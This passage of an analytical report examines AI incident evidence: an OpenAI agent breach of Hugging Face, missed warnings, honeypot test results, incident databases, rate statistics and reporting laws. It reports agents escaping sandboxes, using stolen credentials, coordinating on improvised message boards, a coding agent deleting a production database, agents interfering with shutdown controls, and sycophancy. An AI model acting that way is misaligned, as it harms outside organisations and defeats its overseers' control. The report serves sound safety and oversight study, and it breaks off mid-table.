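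OpenAI also admits that it conducted this review with hindsight. Its monitors became better at recognising this behaviour once staff knew what to look for. The monitors might not do as well with a kind of misconduct that has not yet caused an incident.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. The technical report gives the dates.

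| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no immediate response |
| 27 June | A security alert led to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After a crash, staff found that agents had taken control of the shared software store | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
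| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert revealed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July |

Hugging Face discovered and contained the attack. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible and reported it to the police. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, one day after making the connection but eight weeks after one of its own teams saw agents using a message board. The alert of 19 July came from a later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, not the one on Hugging Face.

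OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped the significance of the message board in early July. If that is right, the GPT-5.6 card probably could not have included a warning about it on 9 July. An honest system card can omit a danger that is visible in the company's own logs.

Several of these failures were human decisions, such as letting the run continue in June. Tests of a model do not measure how well a company responds to an alarm, but the argument that the company's safeguards are sufficient depends on that response. OpenAI now requires staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. An outsider could check whether staff follow that rule by asking for a list of alerts and how long staff took to act on each.

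### How far the outside investigation went

The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days instead of the planned two. They read messages from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. To check how complete the evidence was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

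Nobody could read that much text in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. They found that Sol made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. For example, when an agent used stolen credentials to submit a misleadingly labelled change to Hugging Face's code, Sol did not make clear that the agent had acted maliciously. They saw no sign that Sol lied to them but could not rule it out. A second analysis by a model from another company would have been a useful check.

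OpenAI decided the scope of the inquiry and could remove confidential information from the published version. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

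The scope excluded the missed warnings, OpenAI's response and the training that produced the behaviour. Almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, so OpenAI's account is the only source for the events of May and June. A month earlier, according to The Decoder, METR had called for investigations to establish how an agent's motives arose from its training, but in this case OpenAI answered that question itself.

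### Other incidents in testing

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed break-ins at three organisations, which also happened during cybersecurity tests. A faulty set-up had brought Anthropic's models into contact with real systems, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break through several barriers to reach a real company. Anthropic's incidents are therefore weaker evidence that models tend to try to escape, although Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic replayed one of them with clearer signs that the target was real.

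Such incidents affected the later system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in which Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models. An incident can thus reduce confidence in a set of tests without proving any particular score wrong.

Other incidents involved public services. Anthropic has disclosed that its models filed 20 visa applications on a live government website and sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. One of OpenAI's agents was involved in an incident on the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Filling in a visa form or sending a tip takes no hacking skill, so a capability threshold for cybersecurity would give no warning of such cases. They are the kind of failure that alignment evaluations test for, in which a model acts without considering who will have to deal with the consequences.

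Independent testers can cause incidents as well. In the UK AI Security Institute's own cybersecurity tests, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. With so few runs, the true rate for the same set-up could plausibly be from 4 to 15 per cent. Customers can infer little from this figure about how often agents would do the same in ordinary work.

The institute's case also suggests that OpenAI's message board was not peculiar to that company's software. Wijk and colleagues, citing the institute's account, note that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. OpenAI staff told them that the models in the breach had been making such boards since at least May. Testers who run many agents at once should therefore check whether the agents can reach one another through any shared service, even one not designed for communication.

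In all these cases, testing itself created risk. Developers switch off safeguards for such tests, so the most dangerous configuration may exist only in the laboratory. System cards usually present the tests as evidence about the product. They would be more informative if they also described any harm or escape that occurred during testing.

### GPT-4o and a failure in public use

In an earlier case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users soon complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. GPT-4o's system card, from August 2024, described an earlier version of the model.

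OpenAI explained in a post-mortem on 2 May 2025 that the update had done well in its standard tests and that the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the update because of the favourable results, a decision it later called wrong. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

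The card predated the update, so it made no false claim about the update's sycophancy. Even a new card would have had no sycophancy score to report. The testers' unease was the best evidence available before launch, but a vague impression is hard to put in a table of results. OpenAI promised to give such impressions more weight, to treat behaviour problems as possible grounds for stopping a launch, and to add tests for sycophancy. Its GPT-5 system card, published that August, included sycophancy results.

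The public noticed this failure within days because it appeared in the replies people were reading. The agents' message board lasted for weeks in a part of OpenAI's systems that few people had reason to look at. Wide public use is a good way to discover an obvious fault, but it also exposes users to the fault. A fault in a model that only a few employees use may go unnoticed for much longer, particularly if the company relies on automated graders that check only whether the answer is right.

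### What OpenAI changed after the breach

According to its later post on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it improved security, monitoring and alignment training. In the Astra card's section on internal use, OpenAI reports that it now monitors the model's full reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools. Astra also had to pass alignment tests before OpenAI's staff could use it widely as a coding agent. These measures respond to the danger of models that act before they have a card, although the public learned of the changes only at release.

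OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what the agents had done. Astra's chain of thought also reveals less than Sol's, so the same monitoring might work less well on a similar attack by a newer model.

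In early experiments, OpenAI also found that the instructions it gives its Codex coding agent cut attacks on out-of-bounds infrastructure by more than 99 per cent. This is reassuring for customers who use Codex as supplied, but it also shows that much of the safety they see can come from the product around the model. Research models often run without that protection.

### Is the honeypot test evidence of general improvement?

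The honeypot test was a direct response to the breach. In the test, Sol often attacked a forbidden shortcut, while Astra never did, even though it usually failed at its task and solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3 per cent of runs.

Sol's result came from a test that OpenAI built within two months of the breach. The test used agents that worked separately and exposed the fault more than half the time, so OpenAI could have discovered much of the problem before July if somebody had thought to look for it. The test would not have predicted the message board, but it would have given OpenAI strong reason to doubt that a sandbox was enough.

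Whether Astra's zero reflects a general improvement depends partly on its training. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match the honeypot or reproduce the breach. It did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and it regards the honeypot as a test of whether that training carries over. If this account is right, Astra did not simply memorise the test. But OpenAI's staff finished training Astra after the breach, when they knew which failure they most needed to prevent. OpenAI says it wrote two of its other tests after Astra's training ended, but does not say this about the honeypot.

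Results from less similar tests help to settle the matter.

| Test | Connection to the breach | Sol's failure rate | Astra's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking the honeypot | Same benchmark, with a trap added after the breach | 55.4% | 0% |
| Obeying improper instructions on a simulated message board | Based on what OpenAI learned from the breach | 52% | 0% |
| Working around warnings in office tasks | Different setting, written after Astra's training | 64% | 19% |
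| Causing unwanted outcomes in workplace software, without special instructions | Different setting | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| AISI's supply-chain attacks | Designed by outsiders after several real incidents | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra scored zero on the two tests that most resemble the breach. It also improved a great deal on both kinds of office work, which is hard to explain if OpenAI had corrected only one known fault. OpenAI's most persuasive result comes from the test with warnings, because Astra could not have been trained on it. Astra still failed that test about one time in five, and it did worse than Sol on the test that outsiders designed. The most reasonable conclusion is that Astra learned something broader than how to avoid the honeypot, but not to stay within its permissions in every situation.

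The tests differ in other ways, so the table cannot show how quickly the improvement shrinks as the setting changes. Most of the warnings concerned minor matters, which a model might reasonably treat less seriously than an attack on infrastructure. AISI's test also favours weaker models, because they may fail before they can attempt the attack.

OpenAI has also started to test for contact between agents. In a sample of Sol's honeypot runs, 43 per cent contained speculation about other agents and how to reach them, compared with under 4 per cent for Astra. Astra arguably tried to make contact in 0.2 per cent of runs. Both models almost always found the simulated message board. Sol engaged with it 84 per cent of the time and Astra 27 per cent, though Astra never followed the improper instructions there.

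A simulated board with prewritten messages is much simpler than hundreds of agents that can answer one another, divide up work and pressure those that hesitate. OpenAI also acknowledges that none of its measurements cover agents contacting other agents that work for the same user in Codex, a behavior it had already noticed in internal testing.

A developer should keep running a test built after an incident, since a later model could easily regain the old fault. But a pass becomes less informative with each new model, because the developer's staff know the test and may come to train against it, even unintentionally. The developer could preserve some of the test's value by having outsiders write new versions that keep the cause of the incident, such as an impossible task and an unguarded shortcut, but use a different benchmark and a different kind of shortcut. The developer would see those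 versions only after it finished training the model.

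## What can an accumulated incident record show?

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents so that researchers can look for patterns across cases. Their collections range from 30 entries to more than 14,000, mainly because the organisations look in different places and disagree about what to count.

### How the main records are made

Volunteers supply the AI Incident Database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had received 5,866 submissions, mostly news articles, and that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. Most contributors submit what they happen to read, so coverage depends partly on the reading habits of a small group. Human editors group the submissions into incidents, which include near misses as well as actual harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) reports a total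 of 1,505 incidents on 17 June 2026.

The MIT tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. MIT's *Incident overview* explains that a language model sorts them by cause, type of risk and other features. Only 2 per cent happened before a system was deployed, so neither collection covers much of what happens during testing inside companies.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automates more of the work. It takes clusters of articles from a news service and uses language models to classify each one as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. If articles about one event appear more than four days apart, the software may treat them as separate events, so a later lawsuit or long feature can add a second entry for the same event. A single entry can also combine several events. For example, the OECD's *AI Models Cause Security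 Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) covers breaches by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Three newer collections cover only AI agents. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, such as security advisories, research papers and court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records, each with a link and a supporting quotation. They set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database contains 30 incidents, including deleted databases, intrusions and agents that interfered with shutdown controls, according to ITWeb, a South African news site. Manifold Security, a company that sells software for monitoring agents, keeps a ledger of harmful actions that an agent's operator did not intend.

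| Record | What it counts | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harm or near harm involving any AI system | 1,505 incidents | 17 June 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Harm and plausible future harm in the news | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | First half of 2026 |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database's incidents, reclassified | No separate total | 2026 |
| Agent Incident Registry | Agent failures, attacks on agents and security demonstrations | 487 records | 5 September 2026 |
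| Vienna database | Incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022 | 30 incidents | Autumn 2026 |
| Manifold's ledger | Harmful agent actions that the operator did not intend | 59 incidents | 30 October 2026 |

These totals don't show how many agent incidents have become public. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* selected 695 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar repository. That is more than 20 times as many as the Vienna database has.

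Some of the difference comes from how people divide events into incidents. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out that there is no agreed way to separate one incident from the next, or to count harm that one model causes to many people. When OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online, ITWeb called them 53 cases, but an editor could reasonably enter them as one incident. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries in the AI Incident Database about chatbots and self-harm in 2025, and used software to estimate that these described between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations.

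### Slow and incomplete disclosures

Manifold's ledger shows how little companies explain when they disclose an incident. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger's 59 incidents took place between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies gave a full root cause in 24 per cent of cases and the exact model and version in 12 per cent, or about seven incidents. In the other 52 or so, readers cannot be sure which system card applies.

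The usual delay is probably longer than 70 days, because the ledger can include only incidents that companies have already disclosed. It would not yet include, for example, an agent's misconduct in August that a company reveals the following spring. The delay is also measured from the agent's action rather than its discovery, so readers cannot tell from the median how much of the delay came from companies failing to notice incidents and how much from their reluctance to publish them.

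Manifold has a commercial reason to draw attention to poor disclosure. Harff's *An AI agent leaked Instagram and Facebook user data* describes it as a start-up that has raised $8 million and makes software that alerts developers when an agent strays. Its figures may still be right, but Manifold itself judged whether each explanation was full, and another reader might be more generous. Others can more easily check the share of disclosures that name an exact model version.

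### Why a count is not a rate

The number of reports that reach the public depends on four things:

expected reports = exposure × incident rate × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

Exposure is the amount of use, such as the number of tasks agents carry out. The incident rate is how often a task goes wrong. An incident enters the public record only if someone notices it and someone who knows about it makes it public. In this invented example, agents are exactly as safe in the second year as in the first.

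| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Incident rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Chance of detection | 10% | 40% |
| Chance of disclosure once detected | 50% | 50% |
| Expected reports | 5 | 40 |

Use has doubled and companies have become four times better at noticing incidents, so reports rise eightfold even though the incident rate per task hasn't changed. Dividing by the number of tasks corrects only for the growth in use, so reports per million tasks still rise from five to 20. Conversely, if the incident rate doubled while companies disclosed half as large a share of the incidents they detected, the number of reports would stay the same.

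Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel in which someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it before an incident can reach a database. The database's staff or software must then find the report and judge that it fits their definition. If incidents had an even chance of passing each of these six steps, about one in 64 would reach the database. Sudden, dramatic events with English-speaking victims are the most likely to get there, and harm from a credit-scoring system that quietly disadvantages people in certain postcodes is much less likely to. Automatic monitoring does not solve the problem of detection. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

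A rising count therefore has several possible explanations. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* summarises a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found 698 scheming-related incidents in more than 180,000 transcripts that people shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. Incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period. OraCore presents this as a rise in misbehaviour, and it may be one, but the number would have risen just as much if twice as many people were using agents and each was about two and a half times as likely to post a strange transcript. Dividing 698 by 180,000 also doesn't give a failure rate, because people seldom post transcripts of an agent doing its job.

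### Estimating a rate from imperfect data

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate exposure from harm by asking how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when people in the United States sought support. Matching entries in the OECD monitor rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but after removing duplicates and general articles, the researchers had one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

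They then estimated the true totals from web traffic, user numbers and figures from OpenAI, which had said that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

| Estimate for US users | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
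| Share with such a response | 60% | 33% | 44% lower |

Total harm rose, even though any given conversation became less likely to cause harm. Someone who followed only the OECD monitor would have seen a nearly tenfold increase and might have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to talk to.

The totals are probably too high, because OpenAI measured the share of poor responses on conversations it described as challenging, and the researchers applied that share to all conversations of this kind and to every company's chatbot. The trend is more believable, because an error that affects both years equally does not change it. But the evidence that chatbots improved comes from OpenAI, which makes the most popular one. The researchers' model gives a 58.6 per cent chance that harm per conversation fell while use grew, a 9.8 per cent chance that it got worse, and a 31.6 per cent chance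 that the data are inconclusive.

They argue more generally that comparing two periods is safer than estimating a total, because a bias that is the same in both periods cancels out. This holds for a database whose editors and sources stay the same, but not for agent incidents in 2026, because companies began searching their old logs after the Hugging Face breach, and the share of incidents detected must have jumped within weeks.

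### Tens of thousands of private cases

Companies may know of far more cases than any public total includes. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Ten days earlier, OpenAI's latest disclosures had been reported to include six new incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, more than 300 incidents were under investigation for every entry in Manifold's ledger.

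The two numbers measure different things, though. Mills's figure includes unsuccessful attempts to get round a safeguard, and some cases come from tests meant to make a model misbehave. Most of the cases in the figure are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Mills also notes that developers conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If models misbehaved in 4 per cent of 500,000 runs, testing alone would produce 20,000 cases without affecting any customers.

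Her sources are unnamed, and nobody outside can check how they defined an incident. Mother Jones' *AI companies say they're investigating tens of thousands of rogue bot incidents* (2026) retold the story under a headline that attributes the number to the companies, which makes it seem better established than it is. If the sources are even roughly right, public collections contain a small part of what developers have seen, selected by companies and journalists. That would not show that companies are hiding tens of thousands of accidents.

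### What a record can support

A single well-documented entry shows that a failure can happen. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) names the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the product that ran it, Cursor. Other businesses can learn from this case without knowing the failure rate, by keeping their backups where an agent cannot delete them.

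A larger collection can show that a mechanism recurs. The Agent Incident Registry records 92 failures that no attacker provoked, 87 of which harmed someone. Agents ran destructive commands or published material without being told to. When the same failure occurs in products from several companies, it is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's software.

This reasoning works only if the reports come from different people. In 336 of the registry's records, a generative AI agent took the action itself, and a single security research site was the main source for 75 of these. Researchers who specialise in one kind of attack will find many examples of it, so the number they find reflects their interests more than how agents usually fail.

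Incident records could also show which safeguards failed and which held, but at present they rarely do. Kumar and colleagues found that the sources for 390 of their 487 records contained no information about how any safeguard had performed. Companies seldom publicise attacks that their defences stopped, so if a safeguard works nine times in ten, the record may include only the one failure. Comparing safeguards would require reports of their successes too.

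Incident records have their clearest advantage over tests in revealing new kinds of failure, such as the agents' improvised message boards. But new failures are easy to overlook in a database with fixed categories. When Kumar and colleagues sorted records by trigger, they had to put 113 under "other". Sidhu and colleagues warn that categories designed before today's type of language model would now put most incidents under "other". Editors can reduce the problem by keeping full descriptions, so that later researchers can re-sort old cases.

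### What a record cannot support

The proportions in an incident database can be as misleading as the total number of records. In the Agent Incident Registry, 38 per cent of records involved actual harm to someone, but that share varies widely with how the event became public.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in the real world | 110 | 92 |
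| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A flaw that someone reported to the developer | 199 | 2 |
| A researcher's demonstration | 86 | 3 |

If researchers published another 200 harmless demonstrations, the overall share would fall from 38 to 27 per cent without any agent becoming safer. Kumar and colleagues therefore present the 38 per cent as a description of their collection, not of agents in general.

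The same problem creates an apparent link between autonomy and harm. Among the 336 records of generative agents that acted, harm occurred in 8 per cent of cases involving assistants and 54 per cent of those involving fully autonomous systems. But most of the assistant records are demonstrations or reported flaws, while more than half of the records for fully autonomous systems are real-world attacks or failures. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue so that each group had the same mix of sources, the figures were 42 per cent for assistants and 45 per cent for fully autonomous systems. Greater autonomy may still be more dangerous, but these data cannot be used to establish that it is.

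Ranking developers by their number of incidents would penalise those that look hardest. Virtualization Review's *Now Claude AI Goes Rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,006 test runs. A developer that had never searched its logs would have reported none. Comparing models by incident count also requires the number of runs for each. Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* reports that 17 of 19 unauthorised actions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. If the institute ran both models equally often, those figures would suggest that Mythos 5 was more prone to such actions, but if it mostly ran Mythos 5, the difference could reflect the number of runs.

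An absence of reported incidents is weak evidence that none have occurred. Suppose 100 incidents occur and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming public. The chance that none becomes public is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The absence of reports would be stronger evidence if outsiders knew that someone had been looking for incidents and would have published any they found.

### How aviation and medicine find signals

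Aviation has long learned from reports that cannot show how often problems occur. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States voluntarily report mistakes and near misses to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA merges reports of the same event and warns that its collection can show neither total frequency nor a stable trend. But if a pilot reports a confusing runway sign, an inspector can check the sign without knowing how many pilots read it correctly.

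Aviation investigators look beyond the person who made the final mistake. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a scheme that sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, poor supervision and the organisation's own practices. A similar investigation of an AI agent would ask why the model acted as it did, who gave it credentials and whether anyone ignored an alarm.

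Medicine regulators face a problem closer to that of AI databases. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects, but the reports do not reveal how many people took the drug without trouble. Statisticians look for signals by comparing the mix of complaints about one drug with the mix for all the others. A common measure is

reporting odds ratio = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d)

where a is the number of reports linking the drug to a particular reaction, b is the number of other reports about that drug, and c and d are the same two numbers for all other drugs.

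Researchers could apply this to AI agents. Suppose that 30 reports about one agent involve deleted files and 70 involve something else, while the figures for all other agents are 50 and 450. The ratio is (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (50 ÷ 450), or about 3.9. If the first agent's use doubled, both of its counts should double and the ratio would stay the same, so researchers don't need to know how much each agent is used. The ratio would also stay the same if the agent's users became more willing to report every kind of fault.

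But a ratio of 3.9 does not mean that the agent deletes files 3.9 times as often. It might have few other faults, so that deletions make up a larger share of the complaints about it. A famous case could also make its users more likely to report deletions. Medicine regulators treat a high ratio as a reason to examine the individual cases and then, if necessary, to study a group of patients of known size. AI researchers can already examine individual cases, but they would need developers' usage data for the second step.

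### Where the comparison breaks down

A medicine is easier to identify than an AI product. Tablets with the same name and dose should contain the same substance, but a chatbot can change several times under one name, and its behaviour also depends on its instructions and tools. Combining all reports about ChatGPT or Claude would therefore mix many different products. Statistical methods from medicine will have little usable data until disclosures name the exact version more often than in Manifold's 12 per cent of cases.

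The witnesses are also different. A pilot knows when two aircraft came too close, and a patient notices a rash. An agent's misconduct may be visible only in its developer's logs, and the employees who read those logs work for the company that the report would embarrass. A confidential channel outside the company, like NASA's, might help these employees come forward, but they would still have to decide what they could safely share. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases usually lack sensitive evidence, such as an agent's chain of thought, that could explain why it acted.

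Aviation reporting and side-effect reporting deal mainly with accidents, whereas many AI incidents involve people who hide what they are doing. MIT's tracker classes about half of its incidents as intentional. Mengesha and colleagues could not establish a trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not announce their attempts and failed attacks usually go unreported.

Finally, one faulty model can behave the same way in millions of conversations on the same day. A thousand reports may then reflect one cause, so they are not independent evidence. An advantage is that a developer can correct the fault everywhere at once, while an airline has to retrain its pilots one by one.

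### Linking incidents to system cards

Incident records and system cards would be more useful if readers could move between them. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep three kinds of information for investigators: activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the system used. A shorter public incident entry could draw on the same information and link it to the relevant part of the system card.

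| Information in the incident entry | What to compare in the system card | What readers could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | The version that testers used | Whether the tests covered the product that failed |
| Active safeguards and how each performed | Safeguard evaluations | Whether a safeguard failed, was missing or was switched off |
| The agent's tools and permissions | The set-up for agent tests | Whether the agent could do more than in the tests |
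| The trigger: an attacker, a user or neither | The scenarios in alignment tests | Whether anyone had tested for this kind of failure |
| The number of comparable uses | Any forecast of the failure rate | Whether the forecast was too low |

Developers could also cite incidents in their system cards. Enkrypt AI's public website, *Agent Incident Registry*, gives each event a permanent number that a card could use. The developer would add a dated note stating which claim the incident affects. Sometimes the note would explain why the claim still stands. For example, the GPT-5.6 card's statement about attacks on hardened targets still held after the Hugging Face breach, but readers would have benefited from knowing that Sol agents had taken part.

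Such notes have to appear quickly. OpenAI published Astra's card 56 days after Sol's, so if an incident were disclosed after Manifold's median of 70 days, customers might already have moved to the next model. Publishing a brief note early, with a promise of a fuller account later, would be better than waiting for a complete explanation.

### Turning incidents into tests

An incident record can show what a set of tests has missed. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a benchmark that combines 17 tools with 62 attacks into 1,054 cases. Every case is a prompt injection, so the benchmark includes nothing like the 92 failures in the registry that involved no attacker. It also corresponds to only three of the registry's 12 types of system, such as coding agents and browser agents.

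Running InjecAgent more often would not have revealed this gap. To fill it, testers would have to give agents ordinary work with ambiguous instructions, excessive permissions or a tool that stops responding. The number of records in the registry does not show how many tests each problem needs, because it depends on what people disclosed. Testers can better decide that from how severe the problem is and how easily it can be prevented.

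Some groups are already recreating individual incidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites a benchmark from Squidbrake that replays 12 real ones involving agents. A good replay should first make the original version of the model fail. If it doesn't, the testers have probably left out something that contributed to the incident, and a newer model's success proves little. Once the original model fails, testers can change one condition at a time, such as by removing a password or adding a warning, to see what prevents the failure.

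### Publishing exposure

When an incident record lacks the number of runs needed to calculate a rate, the developer usually has it. Anthropic disclosed how many runs it had reviewed, so readers of PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* could calculate a rate of about two break-ins per 100,000 runs. The UK institute's rate, 10 in 122 runs, was nearly 4,000 times as high.

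Much of this difference probably comes from the choice of denominator. Anthropic was looking for tests that had reached the internet when they should have been sealed off, so most of its 141,006 runs presumably never gave a model the chance to attack anyone outside. The institute recorded its cases on the live internet. A fairer comparison would use only runs in which the model could reach a real target. Developers should therefore publish the number of runs or tasks in which a given failure was possible, such as runs with internet access or tasks in which an agent had permission to delete files.

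Companies may not want rivals to know exactly how many customers use each product, but they could publish a range. If a company reported that agents had completed between one and two million tasks with a certain permission, readers could still distinguish a failure that happens once in a thousand tasks from one that happens once in a million, provided they also knew how well the company detects such failures.

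OpenAI promised in September 2026 to report and investigate misalignment, which could improve detection. According to Fried and Sabin, the new process is for reporting safety issues inside the company. Public incident records will improve only if OpenAI also publishes the results, ideally including how many reports its staff made and how many they confirmed.

### New capabilities and near misses

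A more basic objection is that past incidents are weak evidence about models with new abilities. Every entry in a database describes something an existing system did, usually with limited harm. A model that can design a pathogen would pose a danger with no precedent in the record, and the first catastrophe of its kind could come after years of entries about minor accidents such as deleted files. Counting those accidents more carefully would not show how likely such a catastrophe was.

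Near misses provide a partial answer, because a disaster often requires several protections to fail. Suppose an agent could cause serious damage only by leaving its sandbox, obtaining a credential and avoiding the company's monitors. A record might contain 500 escapes, 50 in which the agent also obtained a credential, and none in which it avoided the monitors. From this record, the developer can learn that the first two protections are unreliable and that safety now depends on the third. If the next model is better at hiding its reasoning, the developer has grounds to worry before any harm occurs.

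Learning from near misses works only for dangers that develop through steps somebody has already seen. A more capable model might overcome all three protections in the same way, or avoid them by persuading an employee to act for it. Learning from near misses also requires a system for collecting them. Sidhu and colleagues found that mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The OECD's hazards are a poor substitute because they include general accounts of possible vulnerabilities as well as events that nearly caused harm. Developers still have to rely on capability evaluations for abilities that no earlier model had, because an ability can't lead to near misses until a model has it.

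## What can regulators do with each kind of evidence?

Laws in Europe and several American states now require developers to disclose some evidence that they used to publish voluntarily. Developers must describe a model's risks when they release the model and report certain incidents to the authorities afterwards.

The European Union's AI Act has a Code of Practice, a set of detailed commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which as amended closely resembles SB 53, takes effect in January 2027.

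| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, by default those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers, defined much as in California |
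| Duty at release | Send a detailed model report to the EU's AI Office | Publish a report on the model's abilities, limits and risk assessments | Much the same as in California |
| What triggers an incident report | Serious harm to people, rights, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; under the Code, a serious cybersecurity breach | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm | Much the same as in California |
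| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| What the public sees | A summary of the model report, where needed | The release report, the developer's safety framework and a yearly anonymised summary of incidents | The release report and the framework |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

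National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) adds that only California's attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the state's reporting rules. These penalties are small for such large companies. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while a developer with a turnover of $20 billion could face a European fine of $600 million.

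Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Until then, state officials will mostly have to judge developers by the developers' own accounts.

### The public card and the regulator's copy

A system card can serve as the report California requires when a model is released. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company. These summaries, which the public does not see, partly make up for the lack of a system card before a model is released, but they contain little that officials could use to verify them.

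The European model report contains much more. Companies that sign the Code must explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable, how large a safety margin remains, and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. They must also supply at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Reed and colleagues found no example questions in the public reports of 2025, and no account of what result would have changed the company's judgement. The AI Office should now be receiving both, so its officials can question a release decision in ways that readers of the card cannot.

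| What a regulator can do | Use of the public card | What a fuller report adds | Known use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
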